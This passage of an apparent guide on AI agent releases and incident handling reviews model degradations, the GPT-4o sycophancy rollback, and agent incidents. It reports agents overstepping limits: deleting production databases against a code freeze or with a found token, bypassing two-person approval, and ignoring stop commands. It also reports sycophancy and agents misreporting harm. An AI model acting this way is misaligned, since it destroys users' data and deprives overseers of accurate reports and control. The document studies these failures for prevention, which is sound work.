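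The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The line also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

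A suite of a few hundred cases can easily miss a drop of that size. A team that runs enough evaluations will also see one of them drop that much by chance. Here the same evaluation fell for two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say how many cases the evaluation had or how many evaluations it ran.

The dates help explain why the complaints were confusing. The effort change and the caching bug were both live from 26 March to 7 April, and none of the three changes was live between 10 and 16 April. A user who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have had no trouble before 16 April, while a colleague might have struggled for weeks. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

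The three changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API, but they did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same harness. A shop that had built its refund agent with the toolkit could have had a worse agent without editing its own prompt, which is a good reason to list the toolkit's version in the release manifest.

It is hard to say how much worse Claude Code became. The head of the security firm TrustedSec put the fall in code quality at 47% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which covers only the brevity instruction. Anthropic published no figure for the caching bug. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, a code security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus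 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These differences are tiny and are between models, not versions of the harness, so they aren't evidence that Claude Code got worse.

### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the previous summer, with three faults in the servers that run its models. It describes them in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests there, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same server, so some people had a bad agent for a long time while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

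From 25 August, a faulty server configuration occasionally made the models produce tokens (word fragments) that should almost never appear. An English reply could contain a Thai word, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight.

The remaining fault appeared after engineers tried to fix an older one. At each step a model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and many chips share the work of finding the likeliest ones. Some of Anthropic's chips calculated at different levels of precision and could get different results for which token was likeliest. When that happened, the likeliest token was sometimes dropped from the list. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The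 workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the likeliest tokens. With the workaround gone, this method gave completely wrong results for certain models and batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

Before these releases, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and sent changes to a small canary group. It admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It says Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a task can pass despite a corrupted token. It also says privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

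A test suite was unlikely to catch the routing error in its early weeks. If the team had sent 1,000 test cases through the live servers, about eight would have gone to the wrong ones. Even if all eight had failed, the score would have dropped by only 0.8 percentage points. On a separate test server, no test cases would have been misrouted. Comparing scores between groups of servers would have worked better, because the damage was concentrated in one group.

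User reports contained evidence of the problem, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them with particular changes. It opened an investigation only in late August, and when complaints jumped on 29 August it didn't immediately suspect that day's load-balancing change. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, considers this case notable because complaints that models have got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

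According to the notice that Willison quotes, the trouble with Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours and ended early on 28 August, when Anthropic rolled back a server update for that model. The dates match those of the corrupted output, which continued in Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic seems to have withdrawn the update from Opus 4.1 while the same fault continued in Sonnet 4 for five more days.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

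Although GPT-4o was a chat model rather than an agent, OpenAI's decision to release an update to it is the best-documented case of a team overruling its own testers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company gave all ChatGPT users a sycophantic version, which agreed with and flattered them excessively. It also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced anger and doubt.

The update went through offline tests, safety tests, trials by expert testers, and an A/B test with a small number of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. People in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to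 the good test results and released it.

The choice wasn't absurd, since a company that held back every update a tester disliked would release very little. But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model, and its A/B tests also use those ratings, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well in them. The refund shop's faulty prompt would have done well in such a test too, since customers complained less on the day it was live.

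OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. That is far longer than AWS's five-minute target, though few teams have to restore a model for hundreds of millions of people.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI's post-mortem, however, states that internal hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the channel wasn't a formal part of testing, but someone who read only the post-mortem would think that the testers had just a vague unease.

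The rollback also restored a flawed version. OpenAI went back to its late-March update, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. Going back further would have removed improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Choosing a baseline in advance, as AWS recommends, would have helped only if OpenAI had tested that baseline for sycophancy.

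After the rollback, OpenAI changed its launch rules so that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, could block a release even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. The company also added sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned an opt-in trial phase, and promised to announce even small updates. It hadn't announced the update it rolled back beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle.

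### Codex and Grok

OpenAI's coding agent Codex drew growing complaints from mid-September 2025, and the company assigned a group of engineers to investigate full-time for a week. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, accuracy fell when Codex summarised a long conversation more than once, and a bug made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A new feedback command was especially useful because it let engineers trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had served the user. Anthropic had lacked that kind of link between complaints and causes a few weeks earlier.

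OpenAI's engineers also ran evaluations on every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards and found no loss of quality, although there was one. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by the outside developer johnzfitch, traces it to version 0.43, released on 1 October. A new security step deleted some of the settings that tell programs where to find their libraries. Tools that Codex started could then no longer find fast libraries for mathematics or graphics chips, and used slow ones without warning. In the developer's benchmark, a calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. Only certain setups were affected, many of them in scientific computing, so an ordinary test machine would not have shown the problem. The engineers had noticed Codex retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, which slow libraries could also cause, but they attributed it to the model's persistence.

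OpenAI merged a fix on 9 January 2026, a day after johnzfitch reported the fault, and credited the report in its release notes. The fault can't explain the September complaints because it didn't exist then.

xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to public posts on X, had a shorter and louder failure. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's timeline. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July 2025, an update accidentally brought a set of deprecated instructions back into use. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning and disabled the bot 16 hours after the update. A release manifest that listed every instruction file might have exposed the mistake before anyone saw a reply.

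### How long the faults lasted

The times in this table run from the release, or from the end of the rollout for GPT-4o. Where a company doesn't say when it detected the problem, the table shows the latest it could have done so.

| What changed | First signal | Time to detection | Time to reversal | Promised remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower default effort | User complaints | Complaints came soon, but Anthropic accepted them only by day 34 | 34 days | Longer trials and gradual release of changes that may reduce quality |
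| Claude Code: caching bug | User complaints | Within 15 days | 15 days | More staff on the public build, better code review |
| Claude Code: brevity instruction | A broader evaluation | Within 4 days | 4 days | Broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt |
| Claude servers: misrouted requests | User complaints | About 3 weeks until an investigation began | 30 days to the first fix, 42 on most platforms | Continuous quality tests on live servers |
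| Claude servers: corrupted output | User complaints | Within 3 days for Opus, 8 for Sonnet 4 | 3 and 8 days | Tests for unexpected characters |
| Claude servers: lost tokens | Fault seen in Haiku 3.5, then complaints about Opus 3 | Within about 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | About 10 and 18 days | More sensitive evaluations |
| GPT-4o: sycophantic update | Expert testers' doubts before launch | 2 days | 4 days | Behaviour problems can block a launch |
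| Grok: deprecated instructions | Bad public replies | The next morning | 16 hours, by disabling the bot | Old code removed, system prompt published |
| Codex: missing libraries | User complaints | 99 days | 100 days | Security step removed from the program |

Detecting the problem took most of the time in these incidents. Once somebody had identified the library fault in Codex, OpenAI repaired it in a day, and Anthropic removed the brevity instruction as soon as it saw the lower score. Rolling back in five minutes instead of a day would have made little difference in most of these cases. The effort change was an exception, because everyone at Anthropic who worked on it knew what had changed, but the company took time to decide that it was a mistake.

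People easily noticed Grok's replies and GPT-4o's flattery, but faults that made code slightly worse or affected only some sessions lasted for weeks. The brevity instruction was the only fault found through an evaluation, which engineers ran because users were already complaining. The refund shop can't count on similar help from its customers, because they don't discuss problems on developer forums.

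### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Each company investigated itself, except in the case of the library fault in Codex, and each had customers it could lose. Nolan reports that Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong with Claude Code and that users were largely to blame, then said that some of the changes were for users' benefit, and only later published its post-mortem. Many customers suspected that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had strained its infrastructure, but that the Claude Code faults had specific technical causes. Lowering the default amount of reasoning saves both time and computing power, so either motive could explain the change, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

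Early explanations can also be incomplete without any intent to mislead. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic announced that it had resolved two bugs (Willison, 2025), but the full post-mortem later described three.

Users' reports also have weaknesses. One user quoted by Nolan responded to the April post-mortem by writing that Claude Code had been barely usable for the past couple of days, but Anthropic had already reversed all three changes by then. Claude Code may have had another fault, or the user may have had a run of bad luck with an erratic agent.

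Companies often publish no post-mortem for small faults. In January 2026, an online discussion covered an independent project that tests Claude Code every day. Thariq, from the Claude Code team, wrote there that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. That comment is far from a full account, and many faults probably don't get even that. A co-author of SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, wrote in the same discussion that the project appeared to run only 50 tasks once a day, and suggested 300 tasks at least five times a day. Chance can move a day's score by up to 14 percentage points in either direction with 50 runs, but by only about 2.5 points with 1,500.

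The durations in the table are not typical of all bad releases, because companies have little reason to write about faults they fixed within minutes and can't write about faults nobody has found.

Causes also look more obvious afterwards. Readers who learn that complaints about Claude jumped on the day of a load-balancing change will connect the two, but engineers at the time had many other changes to consider. The same applies to the testers' doubts about GPT-4o. Judging whether OpenAI should have listened requires knowing how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI hasn't published that count. If such false alarms came with every second release, the new rule could block many good updates.

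### Whether the remedies worked

After the server faults of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live systems. When users complained about Claude Code the following spring, the company could immediately confirm that its API and servers were unaffected, which suggests it had become better at checking the part that had failed before. But the new faults were in the harness, and its evaluations again didn't reproduce them at first.

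Both companies decided that more of their staff should use exactly the same product as customers. OpenAI moved all internal use of Codex to the public setup during its October investigation, and Anthropic promised a partial switch in April 2026. This is sensible and might have exposed the caching bug sooner. But the library fault in Codex was already live when OpenAI's staff switched, and none of them found it. Employees can use the same software as customers but have different computers and do different work.

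The best measurements concern sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company's offline sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so if the test used a similar score, some of the improvement may only show that the model had learned to satisfy it. Early A/B tests on live traffic are more convincing, with sycophantic replies 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a further update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80% in the areas it covered.

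These figures show that the models improved, but not whether the new launch rules would stop another bad update. The pressure that shaped the April decision also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

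A harmless episode suggests what the new rules could miss. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was strangely overfamiliar, and OpenAI found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of replies but two thirds of the uses of "goblin", a rate per reply nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Engineers found the connection by comparing groups of users, much as the shop's staff could group wrong refunds by manifest.

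By then the habit had spread to replies without the personality, and some of those replies had gone into the training data for later models. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit. Staff noticed it during testing, and the company added an instruction to suppress it in Codex. No release test would have counted mentions of goblins in advance, and a fault this mild probably shouldn't block a launch. A more harmful habit could spread in the same way, and restoring the previous version wouldn't remove it from the training data.

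Anthropic tested one of its remedies by giving its automated code reviewer the changes that had introduced the caching bug, along with the other code needed to understand them. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. The test covered only one bug, which the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic gives no figure for how often the reviewer flags harmless changes. The refund shop could run a similar test on its whole pipeline by putting the words "in full" back into the prompt of a trial release and seeing which stage, if any, stops the release.

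## What incident records show and how incidents are handled

The post-mortems from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly concern agents that worked less well for days or weeks. Agents have also deleted databases in seconds. Public accounts of these deletions come from customers, suppliers and reporters who had different information, so they often disagree, sometimes about whether the data was lost.

### Replit's deletion during a code freeze

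In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from users' descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then deleted the production database, which held the live application's data. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

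*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody had attacked the agent. Its task seemed to need a database change, it had production credentials, and its development work used the same database as the live site. The freeze was an instruction to the model, so the credentials kept working. The agent also misreported what it had done. Lemkin wrote at the time that it had told him a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked when he tried it. Replit said it would separate development databases from production ones.

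Wang, Alam and colleagues tested whether the shared database could explain the loss. They built an offline project in which the prompt declares a code freeze and running the tests wipes 1,206 records from the production database. In a matched control, the only difference was that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. The results show that a shared database is dangerous even when the prompt declares a freeze. They don't show which command Replit's agent ran, because the researchers reconstructed the test suite themselves. The commercial tools Codex and Claude Code asked for permission and deleted nothing in three runs each, which is too few to show that they are safe.

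### PocketOS and its hosting company

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do this, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

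Crane published this account the next day, before anyone had recovered the data. Railway employee Abdelwahab gave the company's version a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

| Question | Crane, 25 April | Railway, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had less power? | No, every token can do everything | Yes, narrower tokens existed, but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious |
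| Did anything delay the deletion? | No, and nothing asked for confirmation | The dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent called did not |
| What happened to the backups? | They were in the same volume and went with it, leaving one from three months earlier | Separate off-site backups survived, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| Was the data lost? | Three months of bookings were gone | Railway recovered all of it |

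Crane later confirmed the recovery in a message dated 27 April, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). His first post was therefore wrong about the final loss, but he had reported what he could see. After 30 hours, Railway still had not been able to tell him whether recovery was possible.

The recovery took longer than the companies' statements suggest. Railway's chief executive told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane also praised the speed. But the deletion happened on Friday afternoon, and Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane had alerted the chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion. In his post, he quotes a reply but also complains that the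 chief executive had not responded publicly, so it is unclear when Railway's management understood the problem. Most of the delay seems to have come from reaching someone who knew about the off-site backups. A company that depends on a provider should have an emergency contact there and know which backups the provider keeps.

Railway's answer covers only part of the complaint about the token. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and a token limited to staging would probably have prevented this deletion. Crane also wanted tokens limited by operation, so that a token made for managing web domains couldn't delete a database. Abdelwahab mentions such detailed permissions only for outside applications that a user authorises.

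The most widely quoted evidence is the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken its safety rules. Models write such confessions after the event, in reply to an accusation, so they are weak evidence of why an agent acted. Agents' reports can also understate harm. In experiments by Wang, Alam and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs. The main facts of this incident don't depend on the confession, since both companies agree on the broad token, the call that deleted the volume and the missing delay.

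Railway now delays deletions through every interface by 48 hours. Crane noticed within ten minutes, so even a one-hour delay would have been enough to prevent the loss. Abdelwahab's post also advertises Railway's own tools for agents, and it overstates their safety by claiming that their fixed list of functions makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An agent can misuse a permitted function, and the agent in this incident never used the interface that Railway had designed for agents.

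### The dispute over Kiro

People disagree about what to call the cause of an outage involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Kiro was working on a bug at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. It had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve a production change. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and a service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

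In a public response to the press reports this account is based on, Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured access role. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

Both descriptions can be true. Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its access had been narrower, and a careful engineer with the same access might have chosen a smaller repair. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how unusual Kiro's choice was. When Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt the case, no model repeated the deletion, and they note that reports of such cases describe the harmful command but little of the session before it. Even if the cause is called "user error", a safeguard is still needed, because a company that lets agents inherit people's access has to expect some of that access to be too broad. The approval rule would have been stronger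 if the system had required a second person to approve the change itself, whether a person or an agent requested it.

### Three collections of incidents

Researchers have gathered hundreds of such cases, but they disagree about what belongs in a collection.

| Collection | What it includes | What it leaves out | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | Public events from 2022 to September 2026 that involve an agent-specific mechanism, each with a source and a supporting quotation | Deepfakes, bias audits, disputes over training data | 487 records |
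| Study of human-agent failures | Cases from two public databases in which a deployed agent failed a person who used or encountered it | Research findings without a deployed system, cases without actual harm or failure | 695 incidents |
| ROGUE-AI catalogue | Events from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an action that a language-model agent chose caused harm or served an attacker | Research prototypes, faults in the vendor's own infrastructure | 199 incidents |

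*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone showed that harm was possible. Of its 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, the share is 24%.

How an event became public explains most of this split. Only five of the 285 records from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations involve realised harm, compared with 179 of the 202 from failures and attacks in real use. If researchers published more findings in a given month, the share of harmful records would therefore fall even if agents were no safer. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge these limits and disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in which events the registry includes and how it labels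 them.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues define an agent much more broadly. Their 695 incidents include chatbots inventing newspaper articles and a smart speaker playing loud music at two in the morning. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, with a person involved in each of the agent's contributions, and 242 as high autonomy. They sorted the failures into 12 overlapping types. The most common type, with 261 incidents, is an agent going beyond what the user asked. In one example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31.

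The types that matter most for incident handling include fewer incidents. In 60 incidents, someone could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. In 42 incidents, people tried and failed to stop the agent or hand the work to a person. One agent deleted more than 200 emails from a Meta researcher's inbox, despite repeated stop commands from her phone, before she reached her computer and ended the program. An Australian telecoms company's agent kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. A stop control should therefore work outside the conversation with the agent, for example by closing its access to a tool.

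The ROGUE-AI catalogue, which Wang, Alam and colleagues compiled, gives the clearest count of causes. They label each incident with the cause closest to the agent's decision:

| Root cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with harm in real use |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed instructions from an untrusted source | 82 | 2 |
| It took a high-impact action without a check, such as a confirmation or a limit | 27 | 21 |
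| It went beyond its task | 27 | 10 |
| It acted on the wrong system, file, person or amount | 25 | 23 |
| It broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | 7 |
| Other causes | 30 | 9 |

Untrusted instructions account for 41% of the catalogue but only 3% of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use. Of those 72, 62 had no attacker, and the most common harm was lost data. For the refund shop, this suggests that wrong amounts and unchecked payments deserve at least as much testing as attacks. Harmful attacks may be undercounted, though, because victims may not notice stolen data and companies may not report it.

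The root-cause labels are less certain than the counts suggest, because language models assigned them from summaries. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents, it chose the same root cause for 55. Many incidents also have several causes, but the table lists only one for each. In the PocketOS case, for example, the agent acted on the wrong system and nothing checked its authority.

### Safeguards that the replications tested

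Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents as 108 offline tests, most of them with matched controls like the one for Replit. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of control runs. They also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the tests, but that figure includes results from older or weaker models and from tests they revised after a failure. In the main runs with current models, 57 of the 108 tests (53%) produced any harm.

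Rules in the prompt did little to prevent harm. On the tests that the models failed most often, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of runs when the user's message repeated the rule. Warnings that named the hazard and its consequence, added after each tool result, worked better. They reduced harm to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the rate for other models was as high as 62%. A team can only write such a warning if it already knows about the hazard, and if it knows that its tests wipe the production database, it should run them on a separate database.

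No model caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm actions. But with this safeguard, GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a safeguard. When the tools themselves had limits, such as restricted credentials and spending caps, models caused harm in 2% to 5% of runs. These results support using the refund shop's payment cap and ledger check rather than adding another sentence to the prompt.

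### Why the records can't give a failure rate

Incident records miss unreported failures and rarely count successful runs. If the refund agent makes 300 wrong payments in 10,000 runs, a public database will contain one record of this or, more likely, none.

A search of existing databases can miss many incidents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked a sample of 280 records that their search had excluded and found 23 that belonged in their study. At that rate, all 2,775 excluded records contain about 230 relevant incidents, so the 695 incidents they identified are roughly three quarters of those in the two databases. This method cannot estimate how many incidents went unreported.

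The catalogues also give equal weight to events of very different scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents coordinated on a message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The ROGUE-AI catalogue counts this episode as one incident, the same as the deletion of 200 emails. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem as unsolved, along with the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. The paper also found that definitions differ on near misses. The AI Incident Database includes them, while the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, requires actual harm. If the shop's ledger check had blocked all 300 wrong refunds, the event would qualify only under the AI Incident Database's definition.

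Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. The ROGUE-AI catalogue has 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, so the monthly average rose to about 2.6 times its 2025 level. If companies ran agents five times as often in 2026, the number of incidents per run fell. More reporting could also explain the rise.

Comparisons between kinds of agent have the same weakness. Among the registry's 336 records, 54% of those about fully autonomous agents involve realised harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. However, most of the records about assistants are researchers' demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted the full registry so that each group had the same mix of sources, the shares were 45% and 42%. Some of the groups are too small for a precise adjustment, but the original gap clearly can't measure how dangerous autonomy is.

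Individual records can also be wrong. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of the 253 reports they collected, usually changing a number, date or model name, and found two that their sources contradicted. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. The AI Incident Database has the right date for the PocketOS incident, 24 April, but the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, still lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Railway recovered the data, and the 30 hours were the time between the deletion and Crane's post.

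Incident records are better suited to finding kinds of failure that a test suite does not cover. One incident is enough to show that an agent can find a forgotten token, and any team can then search its own files for similar tokens.

### Handling a wrong-refund incident

Suppose the faulty prompt has been live for a day when a support worker notices that a customer received a refund for both a broken kettle and its delivery. The table gives a reasonable order for the response, though not a tested standard. Several steps can overlap, and in a small shop one person may hold several roles.

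| Step | What the shop does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Checks the reported refund and looks for others like it | Anyone can report, and the on-call engineer declares an incident |
| Grade severity | Rates it as moderate, since the sums are small but the errors continue | On-call engineer, and the product owner can change the grade |
| Stop new actions | Switches off payments, cancels wrong ones that are still waiting, and restores the baseline version | On-call engineer, without waiting for approval |
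| Revoke credentials | Replaces the payment key if the agent used it outside its tools or someone else may have it | Security staff, or the on-call engineer in an emergency |
| Preserve traces | Suspends automatic deletion and copies the traces, manifest, memory and payment records | On-call engineer, while the privacy officer decides who may read them |
| Find everyone affected | Compares every payment under the faulty manifest with the amount due | Product owner |
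| Repair | Reclaims the money or writes it off, and removes false notes from the agent's memory | Product owner, with finance staff |
| Notify | Tells customers what they need to know, and contacts suppliers or authorities where necessary | Product owner, with legal staff |
| Investigate | Establishes why the agent paid and why no check stopped it | Product team, while the risk function accepts or rejects the explanation |
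| Add a test case | Puts the kettle order into the evaluation suite | Developer, while the risk function confirms that the faulty version fails it |

People need a way to report incidents because automated monitors miss many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents. At the shop, a support worker who sees an odd refund needs a direct way to reach the on-call engineer. Otherwise the report may sit in a queue until morning while the agent keeps making 12 wrong payments an hour.

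The engineer has to grade the incident before knowing its size. At first the engineer sees one wrong refund of $6, which could be a single mistake or the first of thousands. It is safer to grade by what might plausibly be happening and lower the grade later. A useful scale would be based on how bad the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it is continuing and whether the shop can reverse it. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification for AI incidents, so "moderate" at one company may be "severe" at another.

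Stopping the agent completely would do more harm than the fault. The wrong refunds cost about $75 an hour, but about 420 customers contact the agent an hour, and all of them would have to wait for staff. At three minutes per request, staff would need 500 hours to handle a day's requests. Some customers could also be left halfway through an exchange, with the extra money already charged and no courier booked. Switching off only the payment tool avoids much of this. If the shop can identify damaged orders with a delivery charge, it can hold only those payments.

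The on-call engineer should have permission in advance to take these limited steps. A full shutdown usually needs the product owner, who can weigh the effect on customers and find staff to cover for the agent. But for some faults, such as the agent showing customers one another's addresses, the engineer should stop everything immediately. An agent that is changing a database or moving a service may need to reach a safe point first, because stopping it partway could leave the system unusable. The team should define those points before release, since nobody can work them out reliably during an incident.

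Revoking credentials matters most when the agent has used access it wasn't supposed to have. Closing Cursor would not have disabled the Railway token, which any other program could still have used. At the refund shop, the agent made the wrong payments with the tool it was meant to use, so switching off the tool is enough. Replacing the key could cause a second incident if the shop's ordinary checkout uses the same one. Each agent should have its own credentials, so security staff can cancel them without breaking anything else.

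To find everyone affected, staff need to pick out the incorrect refunds from the 324 that included delivery that day, about 24 of which were correct. They also need to look for customers whom the agent wrongly told that the policy covers delivery, even if it paid them nothing. People who never used the agent may also be affected. In the PocketOS case, they included people who arrived to collect a rental car and found that the firm had no record of their booking.

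A quick data repair can complicate a fuller recovery later. PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. After Railway recovered the full database, someone presumably had to merge it with whatever customers had entered in the meantime. Staff who repair data by hand should log each change so that they can reconcile their changes with the original data if it is recovered.

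Notices should separate what the shop knows from what it suspects. Crane told the public that three months of reservations were gone, when he could only know that he had no access to them. For the refund incident, the shop might not notify customers who were overpaid by $6 if it has decided to write off the money. But it should still correct any false statement of the policy that a customer might rely on for the next order.

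### Finding the cause

"The agent made a mistake" isn't a useful finding, because it doesn't tell anyone what to change. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from fields such as aviation and divide the causes of an incident into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | PocketOS | Refund incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, learning methods, the system prompt and the software around the model | Safety rules existed only as text in the prompt | The prompt said "in full", and the policy check ignored delivery charges |
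| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | A token with full powers, and an interface that deleted at once | The payment tool accepted any amount up to the cap |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or carry out an action | The agent seems to have assumed that the volume belonged only to staging | The agent took "in full" to include delivery |

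Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks like a person. Cognitive errors occur closest to the harm, and system and contextual factors make them more likely. The groups can overlap, but they help a team look for causes before the final error. At the shop, a developer could correct the wording in a minute, but changing the payment tool to calculate the amount itself would also protect against misleading sentences in future.

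To test such explanations, an organisation has to keep more than it publishes. Ezell and colleagues recommend that an incident report identify the exact model and system version, the settings, and the tools with their versions and permissions. It can include a redacted log. Developers and the companies that deploy agents should retain the complete record for investigators:

- **Activity logs.** Inputs and outputs of the model and of each other component, with any written reasoning and the time of each step.
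- **System records.** Documentation, and a log of changes to training, prompts and software.
- **Tool records.** What the agent tried to do, how it got access, what errors it met, and the state of the tool before, during and after the run.

How the agent got access is easy to overlook. An ordinary trace of the PocketOS deletion might show a valid token and a successful call, but not that the token came from an unrelated file and was meant for a different purpose.

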